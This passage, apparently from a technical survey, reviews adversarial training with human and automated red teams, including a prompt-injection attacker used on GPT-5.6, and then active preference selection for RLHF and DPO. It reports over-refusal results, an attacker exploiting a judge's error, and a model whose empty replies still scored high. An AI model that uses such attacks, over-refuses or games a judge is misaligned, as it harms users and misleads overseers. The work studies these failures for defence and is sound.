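The classifier went through three rounds of attack. In the first, contractors wrote examples by hand, and in the second, GPT-3 paraphrased them. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. For each adversarial example they added, the researchers removed one example from the original story data, so the training set stayed at 166,210 examples. By the end, about 11% of these were adversarial.

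The average time contractors needed to find a failure roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining failures also seemed less blatant, often implying an injury instead of describing one. However, the researchers could still find blatant failures with tactics that differed from the contractors'. The training protected the classifier better against familiar kinds of attack than against new ones.

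The training made no visible difference on about 100,000 new examples collected without adversarial search. Every version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. Ordinary performance may still have changed, because two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. A test of this size could easily fail to detect a halving of the rate.

### When a search pays for itself

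If a label costs c and the model fails on a fraction p of inputs, finding a failure by labelling random inputs costs c/p on average. Searching for failures is worthwhile when it costs less than c/p per failure found, including the cost of confirming each one.

Suppose a label costs $0.50, a contractor earns $30 an hour, and each finding needs two labels to confirm it. If the contractor takes 13 minutes per finding, each failure costs $7.50 to find and confirm. Random labelling costs the same per failure when the model fails on one input in 15. At 26 minutes per finding, the contractor's search costs $14 per failure, which random labelling matches when the model fails on one input in 28. If the model fails on one input in ten, random labelling finds a failure for $5 and is cheaper than either search. If it fails on one in 1,000, random labelling costs $500 per failure.

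The story classifier was far beyond the break-even point. Its final version accepted about 74,000 of the new examples, of which two (about one in 37,000) contained injuries. At $0.50 per label, finding one failure by labelling accepted examples at random would cost about $18,500, compared with $14 for a search.

That difference does not measure how much the model improves per dollar. Failures in a random sample come from ordinary use, and the most common kinds are the most likely to appear. A contractor may invent an input that no user would write. If it takes v search findings to improve the model as much as one random failure would, searching pays only when v times its cost per finding is less than c/p. In this example, that means v must be below about 1,300. If search findings don't reduce ordinary failures at all, paying for them is not worthwhile as a way to reduce those failures, whatever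 the price.

Ziegler and colleagues couldn't estimate v because ordinary failures were too rare for their test to detect a change. The twenty-round experiment gives a clearer comparison for a model that fails often. In its first four rounds, adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones and improved the model less.

The break-even point also changes as the loop continues. Retraining can lower p, which increases the effort needed to find each failure by random labelling, but retraining also makes failures harder to find by searching. If a round halves the failure rate and doubles the search time, both methods take twice as much effort per failure and the search keeps its relative advantage. If the round doubles the search time but doesn't change the failure rate in ordinary use, the advantage halves.

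Automated attacks replace most of the contractor's time with computation. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained text classifiers in rounds of 1,000 examples that an attack algorithm had altered by adding a short string of text. The altered examples kept their original labels. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to become robust.

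Howe and colleagues also found that an attacker could maintain its success rate by increasing computation more slowly than the developer did. This helps a developer who needs new failures to train on, but it also helps hostile attackers. The attacker's advantage shrank with larger models.

### Attackers that learn

A language model can also write new attacks, and further training can make it better at finding failures. Usually, the attacker trains against a frozen defender model, and the defender then trains on the resulting attacks. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that alternating in this way is inefficient and can be unstable. Their method, AdvGame, trains the attacker and defender as separate models at the same time, so that each adapts to the other's current behaviour. A third model acts as judge.

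In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a single model as both attacker and defender in a method called Self-RedTeam. They start from 26,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites each request to mislead the defender while keeping its original intent. A judge model rewards the defender for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

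The main control is a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks. Both defenders were tested on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests from the same source as the training requests. The original 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies to 74.2% of them. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 50.5%, and self-play reduced it to 37.2%. On DAN, another collection of attacks, the two methods had failure rates of 10.4% and 10.6%. Both defenders answered about 96% to 97% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Self-play also produced about 50% more training examples, which may account for some of its advantage.

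Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, compared these two methods with their own, AdvGRPO, which updates the attacker and the defender in turn. All the defenders started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The first three columns of numbers show how often each defender gave a harmful reply, and the last shows how often it answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones:

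| Training method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

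AdvGame produced the safest defender, but that defender failed to answer almost one in five of the harmless requests. The AdvGRPO defender answered nearly as many requests as the original model but was more vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks. The larger attacker produced a safer defender on all three tests. Small differences between the methods may not mean much, since Liu and colleagues report that the same original model, with Self-RedTeam, answered 96.0% of the harmless requests.

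These comparisons show that training against an attacker that adapts can be better than training on fixed attacks. They don't show that it needs fewer human labels than random sampling, because they don't include a model trained on the same number of human labels for random requests. The judge also does work that human labellers would otherwise do, so a reduction in human labels could come from the judge rather than from better examples.

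OpenAI used automated red teaming on a much larger scale to train GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in material a model reads during a task. The attacker can test a draft attack against the defender and revise it before submitting it. Training the attacker took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

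In a controlled experiment with a smaller model, the researchers compared attackers that kept learning with frozen ones. The defender improved fastest and became most robust when its attacker kept learning.

For GPT-5.6, the researchers ranked a set of attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain and all tasks in which the model works as a coding agent. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks on each of these tests, and 89% on the test where it did best. It also resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a public competition, a result that includes a manual correction of one grading error. Its improvement over earlier GPT models can't all be due to the red team, because other parts of the training changed too.

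### Finding the same failure again

Rewarding an attacker for every success does little to encourage new tactics. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. If a developer labelled 1,000 of these attacks, only about 137 would use a different one. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, because a tactic stops earning rewards once the defender learns to resist it.

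AdvGRPO's attacks also became narrower during training, even though its defender was adapting. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this narrowing may explain AdvGRPO's weaker results on DAN. They tried two methods of keeping the attacker's wording varied. One increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant tactic unchanged. They propose rewarding new tactics directly.

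Training an attacker against several defenders can make its attacks more varied. In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When the researchers trained one attacker against nine frozen defenders, it learned to look for the weaknesses of each. Many attacks that worked on one defender failed on the others.

This also shows that findings can lose value when a developer changes models. If an input exploits a peculiarity of the old model, the new one may already handle it. In the twenty-round experiment, some of the benefit carried over. ALBERT, a different model, reached 85.8% accuracy when trained on the adversarial examples written against RoBERTa, compared with 83.1% when trained on ordinary examples. This advantage was about half as large as RoBERTa's.

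### Harmless requests in the training mix

Red-team findings can make a model refuse too much, because most of them teach it to refuse. Suppose a training set contains 200 requests about poisons, half harmful and half harmless, and the developer adds 1,000 harmful ones from red-teaming. The correct response to 92% of the requests about poisons is now a refusal, and the model may learn to refuse whenever someone mentions poison. Adding 1,000 harmless questions about poisons restores the balance, but those questions need labels too.

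Anthropic had this problem when it trained classifiers to block harmful conversations. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), training on all the successful attacks from an automated red team made the classifiers flag too many harmless prompts. Anthropic filtered the attacks and could add nearly as many harmless questions about dangerous subjects. The attacks and questions together generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

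Safety scores alone can hide severe over-refusal. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with another safety training method, LLM-LAT. LLM-LAT almost eliminated harmful replies, but on one 8-billion-parameter model it also reduced the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

In self-play, the attacker can look for excessive refusals as well as harmful replies. Paulus and colleagues reward their attacker for getting the defender to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. They chose not to give the attacker the opposite of the defender's reward, because the attacker could then succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal.

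### Findings that are not failures

An automated attacker may also learn to exploit mistakes by the judge. In one of OpenAI's tasks, the defender was told not to use symbols or pictograms, and a program checked its replies. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. Training on that result would teach the defender to avoid Chinese instead of correcting a real fault.

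To check that their gains didn't depend on one judge, Liu and colleagues trained a defender with a different judge model and scored it with the original one. The defender still scored better than the untrained model. They also found gains in tests that used other judges or predefined labels. These results make it less likely that the defender had only learned to score well with the judge it was trained on, but mistakes that several judges share could still go unnoticed.

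False findings make up a larger share of reported failures as the model improves. Suppose the judge wrongly reports a failure in 1% of good replies. If attacks succeed 10% of the time, about one in twelve reported failures is false. If retraining reduces the attacks' success rate to 0.5%, about two in three are false with the same judge, so people have to check more reports for each real failure they find. Human searchers can cause a similar problem. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that contractors tended to submit borderline or ambiguous examples, particularly against the more robust classifiers.

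## Choosing which comparisons people judge

Much of the feedback that shapes chatbots comes from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers can generate far more pairs than people can judge. Sixteen responses to one prompt form 120 pairs, so 10,000 prompts give 1.2 million pairs.

### From choices to a reward model

Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), called its reward. The probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

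P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

If the rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%.

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make people's choices as probable as possible under this formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains a language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually a copy of the same language model saved before this stage.

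Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the reasoning. For any reward function, the language model π that best balances reward against the penalty has a known form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the reference model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

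r(x, y) = β·log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β·log Z(x)

Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley–Terry formula then contains only the probabilities that the two language models assign to the responses:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β·log(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − β·log(π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)))

DPO trains π directly to fit people's choices under this formula. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the first response 1,000 times as likely as under the reference model and the second a thousandth as likely. The formula gives an 80% chance that people choose the first response. At the start of training, π and π₀ are identical, so the formula gives each response in every pair a 50% chance.

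### How much one comparison reveals

The standard analysis assumes the reward is a weighted sum of d features, such as the numbers in a language model's last layer. Let w be the unknown list of weights and z the first response's features minus the second's. A person then prefers the first response with probability p = σ(w·z).

Let c be 1 if the person picks the first response and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the choice is c·log p + (1 − c)·log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to w is (c − p)·z. Fisher information, the usual measure of how precisely data determine a parameter, is the average of this derivative multiplied by its own transpose. Since (c − p)² averages p(1 − p), one comparison contributes

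I = p(1 − p)·z zᵀ

The outer product z zᵀ is a d × d table that holds the product of every two entries of z.

The first factor is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.0475 when p = 0.95. For the same feature difference, a comparison with even odds therefore gives about as much information as five whose outcome is 95% certain.

The information from a comparison also depends on the feature difference, z. If two responses are nearly identical, p is close to 0.5 but z is close to zero, so the choice gives almost no information. With a single feature of weight 1, a difference of 0.1 gives 0.0025 units of information, a difference of 1 gives 0.20, and a difference of 5 gives 0.17. The maximum, about 0.44, occurs at a difference of 2.4, where people pick the better response 92% of the time. Selecting only near-ties can therefore miss the most informative pairs.

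### D-optimal selection

The information from separate comparisons adds up to a matrix H, the sum of p(1 − p)·z zᵀ over all the comparisons so far. With enough data, the plausible values of w form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det H. D-optimal selection minimises this volume by choosing comparisons that maximise det H.

A learner can do this one comparison at a time, because each new comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)·zᵀH⁻¹z. Suppose earlier comparisons gave 10 units of information about how much people value brevity and 1 unit about how much they value politeness. If two pairs are both evenly matched, one that differs by 1 in brevity multiplies the determinant by 1.025, while one that differs by 1 in politeness multiplies it by 1.25, so the learner requests the politeness pair.

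Kveton and colleagues apply this to DPO by treating all but the last layer of the language model as fixed. They prove that the error in the predicted log-odds of each choice falls as d/√n after n comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error still takes four times as many comparisons, so the bound doesn't guarantee the exponential savings possible when learning a threshold from noiseless labels.

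### A prompt that random sampling misses

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show how selecting prompts at random can fail. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, each with two candidate responses, and the developer can collect 500 comparisons. For 9,999 prompts, z = (1, 0). For the remaining one, z = (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights point in the direction (1/2, √3/2) and are large enough that people pick the better response 99.99% of the time on every prompt.

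The random sample has about a 90% chance of missing the unusual prompt and containing no mistaken choices. The best-fitting weights then depend only on the first feature, and the resulting model is right on 9,999 prompts and confidently wrong on the unusual one. Labeling more ordinary prompts doesn't reduce the loss on that prompt.

Das and colleagues' algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), selects the comparison with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z, so it would reach the unusual prompt by its second label. APO can detect from the features alone that earlier comparisons don't cover the prompt, without any evidence that the model fails there.

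The theorem concerns the worst prompt. Averaged over all prompts, the random learner in this example is wrong only once in 10,000. Das and colleagues also prove that APO's worst-prompt loss falls as d·√(κ/T) after T comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). In the example κ is about 100 million, so the bound after 500 comparisons is about 900. The loss it bounds is only about 9, so the bound is too loose to prove that the rule works here, although it does.

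The published version of the paper, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), adds a lower bound of order d/√T for a class of problems in which the possible responses form a d-dimensional cube. APO matches this bound apart from a logarithmic factor and the factor that depends on κ.

### Spending labels on undecided pairs

D-optimal selection and APO reduce uncertainty about rewards even when the better response is already clear. For example, if the first response's reward minus the second's is between 0.5 and 3, the first response is better, even though the range is wide. A range of −0.2 to 0.3 for another pair is narrower, but it includes zero, so either response could be better.

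Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, use this distinction to prove a bound that depends on the particular problem. Their goal is to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair. The main term in the bound is

ρ* = min over sampling plans of max over pairs of zᵀH⁻¹z / (w·z)²

H is the average information per comparison under the plan. The denominator gives more weight to pairs with small reward differences, because they take more precision to rank.

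Suppose each of 100 pairs involves its own feature, and the reward difference is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. APO spreads its labels almost evenly, so it keeps labelling all 100 pairs until it can tell which option is better in the hardest one. This takes on the order of 10,000 labels (100/0.1²). Zhao and Jun's simpler, greedy rule requests a label for the pair whose margin of error most exceeds its estimated reward difference. It stops labelling each easy pair once the answer is clear, so it needs on the order of 200 labels (100 + 1/0.1²).

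About half of those 200 labels go to a pair on which people prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time. A developer who doesn't mind mistakes on such close comparisons could leave that pair undecided, as in the earlier schemes that let a model abstain.

No method can improve on ρ* by more than a constant factor, which is about 2.6 if people never agree on a pair more than 95% of the time. But the full bound has other terms, and for 100 features the theorem's initial phase takes more than 100 million comparisons. Zhao and Jun's practical version starts with five labels per feature instead.

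### Reward models trained on selected pairs

In one of Das and colleagues' experiments, the reward model had to learn a preference for positive film reviews. The pairs came from a pool of 5,000, and a sentiment classifier labelled them. The reward model was more accurate when trained on 250 comparisons chosen by APO than on 2,000 chosen at random.

Das and colleagues also tested APO on conversations from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. After training with 2,000 comparisons each, the APO model's responses beat those of the model trained on randomly selected comparisons 60% to 40%, as scored by another reward model. But they had deliberately built the pool of comparisons so that 56% of its pairs had close rewards, compared with 43% in the conversations they drew from, and they noted that such a pool is likely to hurt random selection.

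Zhao and Jun used the same human dataset without rebalancing it. They kept the language model fixed, trained only a final layer, and averaged the results of 50 runs. Their greedy rule gave consistently higher accuracy than random selection, APO and D-optimal selection. D-optimal selection did well at first but then improved slowly, while requesting the pairs with the smallest estimated reward difference did poorly at first but then improved quickly.

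In a synthetic test, that near-tie rule did far worse than random selection. The hard pairs all involved the same feature direction, so the rule kept selecting pairs that gave little information about the other directions.

The advantage was less certain when Zhao and Jun used the reward models to choose the best of eight new responses. Their rule did better on average, but some of the confidence intervals included zero.

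### Where a tenfold saving comes from

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on a varied set of 200,000 prompts. A larger reward model, itself trained on human feedback, simulated people's choices. They compared four procedures:

- Offline training collects every comparison on responses from the initial model, fits a reward model, and then trains the language model.
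- Periodic training collects new responses from the improved model after every 25,600 comparisons and then retrains both models from their starting points.
- Online training updates both models after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, it generates 16 responses with the current model and requests a choice between two of them at random.
- Informed online training works the same way but selects the pair on which its reward estimates disagree most.

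For the informed version, the researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model, each estimating which response would win. The learner selects the pair with the most varied estimates for labeling. If all the networks predict 50%, the variance is zero and the pair is a known tie. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, so a label would settle a disagreement between the networks. For one prompt about the sentiment of a sentence, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

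Asghari and colleagues found that informed online training with fewer than 20,000 choices matched offline training on 200,000. This tenfold saving comes from the whole system, because the offline procedure lacks fresh responses and frequent updates as well as informed selection. The value of selection should be measured against online training on random pairs, which performs much better than offline training. Informed selection improves on it further, but Asghari and colleagues don't give a separate figure for how many choices selection saves.

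Part of the reduction in feedback comes from keeping online training stable. Models trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal, and both of their online procedures depend on it.

Their 1,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve to each procedure's results and extended both curves, which suggests that a million informed labels would match a billion offline ones. The experiment stopped at 200,000 labels, so the estimate depends on the offline curve holding up to 5,000 times that number.

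### Favouring pairs with a large gap

A second set of experiments changed only which pairs received labels. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated responses to about 60,000 prompts with 30 language models of very different sizes. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the 30 responses, and a large language model judged which was better. The researchers then used each set of labelled pairs to train a model with 8 billion parameters by DPO and to train a separate reward model.

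The table shows the gain over the starting model on each kind of test. The DPO figure is an average over four benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 0.506. The reward model started at 0.290. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the DPO column and 0.02 in the reward-model column as noise.

| Rule | Pair it selects | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
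| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that are both likely to be good | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | One response likely to be good, one likely to be bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | A large model's response and a very small model's | +0.137 | +0.100 |

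For DPO, the rules that selected for a large gap in quality did much better than random selection, and the rule that selected for uncertainty did worse. Double Thompson sampling comes from research on finding the best option while making few bad choices. It found good responses, but the model learned little from comparisons between two good responses.

DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the paper's claim that active selection needs as little as one-sixth of the data. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, a test meant to reflect human preferences, but DRTS also beat random selection on the other three benchmarks, which cover mathematics, following instructions and truthfulness. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000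 actively selected pairs to match the full dataset.

DeltaQwen, the best rule for DPO, used no labels. It paired a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, and assumed that the larger model's response was better. This suggests that on common topics, much of the benefit came from the contrast between good and bad responses, which a developer can sometimes create without collecting labels. However, DeltaQwen produced the worst reward model in the table and lost much of its advantage with two alternatives to DPO, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best.

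The saving is in labels, not computation. The method has to generate 30 responses to each prompt to use two of them.

### When random pairs do as well

Most developers don't have 30 models to draw on, so they generate several responses with the model they are training and choose among those. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection in this setting, using online DPO on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

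Their active rule first picked the prompts for which the model's responses were least predictable, then picked the pairs from these with the largest difference in implicit reward, the quantity β·log(π/π₀) that DPO uses in place of a reward model's score. The random baseline chose pairs from the same kind of pool, with the same number of labels. Automated judges supplied the labels and measured how often each trained model's responses beat those of its starting version.

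Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. These are some of the results:

| Task | Judge | Model | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| General instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
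| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% |

The model in the last row was prone to collapse. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with labels from the Beaver reward model, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across three runs. One collapsed run out of three would produce figures like these. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed in any run.

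Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make training steadier for fragile models, but their full results only partly support this. With a weak judge, Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern on harmlessness but the opposite on general instructions, where active selection lowered its accuracy by 9.4 points on average and random selection raised it by 1.1.

The win rates can be misleading. In one run with the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B's replies shrank from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, it returned an empty reply to all 16 test prompts, yet its win rate was above 70%. Neither way of choosing pairs can correct a judge that scores empty replies above written ones.

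Active selection took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. At $4 an hour for one GPU, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, less than the $0.50 assumed earlier for one label. Active selection would therefore be worth the extra computation if it saved even one human label per cycle, but in these experiments it usually saved none.

### Selecting with the model's own gradients

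A different rule did better on similar models. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient of each response's implicit reward, which measures how that reward would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. The difference between two responses' gradients replaces z, and the learner requests a label for the pair whose difference is least like those of the pairs already labelled. This is close to D-optimal selection, except that the features come from the model being trained and there is no p(1 − p) factor.

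Lin and colleagues tested their selection rule on summaries and long answers, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the learner chose 50 of 3,000 pairs, and a reward model trained on human choices labelled them. The same reward model later scored the results. Their rule gave higher average rewards than random selection, APO and a rule based partly on differences in implicit reward, though on one of the tasks the methods finished with similar rewards for the largest model. They report that the choice of rule generally matters less for larger models, which fits the weak results Oh and colleagues found with a different rule.

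The rule based on implicit rewards performed well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the model's reward estimates are poor early on, so a large predicted difference is often wrong and a label corrects it, whereas later the prediction is usually right and the label only confirms it.

They also found that the best training data depend on the model. They gave two copies of Gemma-2B different initial training and then trained each on three sets of comparisons. One set gave the best win rate for the second copy and the worst for the first. Comparisons chosen for one model may therefore be much less useful when the developer switches to another.

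### The best pair for a reward model and for a language model

Melikidze and colleagues tested rules that favour large gaps, as did Oh and colleagues, but with opposite results. The difference lies in which model is used to measure the gap. In DPO, the size of the update from a pair is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability that the language model's implicit rewards currently give to the chosen response. If q is 0.95, the factor is 0.05. Oh and colleagues' rule favours large gaps in these same implicit rewards, so it tends to select pairs that the model has already learned.

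Melikidze and colleagues measured the gap with a separate reward model, then ran DPO from the starting model. When DPO begins, q is 50% for every pair, even if the better response is obvious to the judge, so the factor is 0.5. Their pool also contained much larger gaps because it combined responses from strong and weak models, whereas sixteen responses from one model may all be about equally good.

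Pairs with a large gap in quality can suit DPO even though each label gives less information about a reward model's weights, as a rough calculation shows. At the start of DPO, every label moves the model by a similar amount towards the chosen response. If people pick the better response 95% of the time, 100 labels give a net of 90 moves towards it (95 minus 5). If they pick it 55% of the time, the net is 10, so the clear pair moves the model nine times as far. But for the same feature difference, the information a label gives about the reward weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that people pick the better response. This is 0.0475 for the clear pair and 0.2475 for the close one, so the close pair is about five times as informative.

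Close pairs still aren't always best for reward models. DeltaUCB's large-gap pairs produced the best reward model in the table above, while InfoMax's advantage over random selection was too small to distinguish from noise. Responses that differ a lot in quality usually also differ a lot in their features, which can outweigh the lower p(1 − p). This is why information peaked at a 92% win rate in the one-feature example.

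None of these experiments had people judge pairs as the learner selected them. Zhao and Jun came closest by using previously recorded human choices. Asghari and colleagues' simulator made random mistakes, but it drew them from the same Bradley–Terry formula that the learner assumed. Real annotators may disagree for reasons the formula leaves out, such as different tastes or a shared bias towards longer answers. A rule that selects for disagreement could then use many labels on differences that no single reward can represent.

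## Label selection for neural classifiers in practice

To train an image classifier or a comment filter, a learner chooses single examples to be labelled instead of pairs of responses. The usual loop starts by training a network on a small set of randomly chosen, labelled examples. A selection rule then ranks the unlabelled examples, people label those at the top, and the network trains again. People usually label examples in batches, because retraining after every label would keep them waiting.

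### The usual rules

Uncertainty sampling ranks examples by the probabilities that the current network gives to each class. It has three common versions:

- Least confidence selects the example whose most likely class has the lowest probability.
- Margin sampling selects the example with the smallest gap between its two most likely classes.
- Entropy sampling selects the example with the highest −Σ p·log p, which is largest when the probabilities are spread evenly over all the classes.

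Least-confidence, margin and entropy sampling rank examples identically when there are two classes, but their rankings can differ when there are more. Suppose the network gives one photograph probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and another 45%, 28% and 27%. Margin sampling selects the first photograph, and the other two rules select the second.

With neural networks, query by committee usually uses several networks trained from different random starting points. BALD imitates a committee by randomly switching off parts of a single network. Diversity rules try to cover the pool. Coreset, for example, selects examples so that every example in the pool is close to a labelled one, measured by the network's internal features. BADGE combines uncertainty with diversity by selecting examples that would change the network a lot and in different ways.

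Unlike disagreement sampling, uncertainty sampling checks only one of the models that fit the labels, so it can skip an example on which the others disagree. A committee checks a few more models but can still miss disagreement. If 10% of the networks that training could produce would answer differently from the rest on some input, all five members of a committee would still agree 59% of the time. Coreset keeps requesting labels in areas where all the candidate models already agree. None of these rules has a general guarantee for neural networks.

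### When uncertainty sampling pays

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, estimated the saving in labels fairly precisely for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. They compared how much information random and uncertain examples give about the classifier's weights. As with comparisons between responses, a label's information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes".

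At the decision boundary, p is 1/2 and p(1 − p) is 1/4. A random example gives less, because the classifier is usually confident. If its probabilities are accurate, it is wrong on an input with probability m, the smaller of p and 1 − p. Since p(1 − p) always lies between m/2 and m, its average lies between half the error rate and the full error rate. Dividing 1/4 by this average gives the factor by which uncertainty sampling reduces the number of labels:

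1/(4·Err) < saving < 1/(2·Err)

Err is the error that remains with unlimited labels. Uncertainty sampling needs 25 to 50 times fewer labels when Err is 1%, but at most two times fewer when it is 25%. This agrees with Hanneke's 2025 theorem, in which the advantage of active learning is also inversely proportional to the best model's error.

The formula holds in the limit of many labels, for data spread symmetrically around the boundary, and for a learner that mixes in some random examples. On 21 real datasets with up to 1,000 labels, Mussmann and Liang found that the saving correlated strongly with 1/Err (0.79) and was at least threefold when the error was below 10%.

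### Selection compared with other ways to use few labels

A developer with few labels can also get more out of them without choosing which examples to label. Data augmentation makes altered copies of labelled examples, for instance by blending two images. Semi-supervised learning uses other data as well, such as the unlabelled pool.

In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (2025), Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi measured these methods separately and together. They trained ResNet18, a small image network, on three collections of photographs. They added 500 labels per round, up to a total of 10,000 to 30,000, and ran every experiment 20 times.

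The best selection rule raised accuracy by 1% to 4% relative to random sampling, averaged over the rounds. Augmentation and semi-supervised learning raised it by up to 60% with randomly chosen labels. The semi-supervised methods included starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, so part of that gain came from labels others had already collected.

Selection still helped when added to the best combination of the other methods. Margin sampling, BADGE and a rule called Galaxy consistently did better than random sampling, with no meaningful difference among the three, but Coreset did not consistently beat it. Selection took 20 to 60 training runs because it requires training a new network each round, whereas augmentation needs only one run. Werner and colleagues therefore recommend using the other methods first and adding selection only to gain the last few percentage points.

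A small gain in accuracy can mean a large saving in labels. If doubling the number of labels would raise accuracy from 80% to 82%, a selection rule that reaches 82% with the original number halves the labels needed. The 1% to 4% figure doesn't measure how many labels selection saved.

### How much the result depends on the set-up

Studies of selection rules often contradict each other. To find out why, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) ran about 4.6 million combinations of settings for *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, using 3.6 million hours of processor time. They tested 28 implementations of selection rules on 92 datasets, and also varied the batch size, the type of model, the starting labels and the split between training and test data.

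Only margin-based rules beat random selection overall, and on most datasets the rules differed by less than 1%. No rule did well on every dataset. Coreset ranked low overall but did much better on a few datasets, including one with a checkerboard-like pattern, where uncertainty sampling can keep choosing points near one part of the boundary.

To see how many settings a study needs, Gonsior and colleagues drew random subsets of the full grid and compared each subset's ranking of the rules with the full grid's ranking. Subsets with fewer than about 2,000 settings often disagreed with the full grid, while those with more than about 4,000 gave nearly the same ranking. Five of the 17 earlier studies they list used fewer than 1,000 settings, so those studies' rankings could easily have come out differently.

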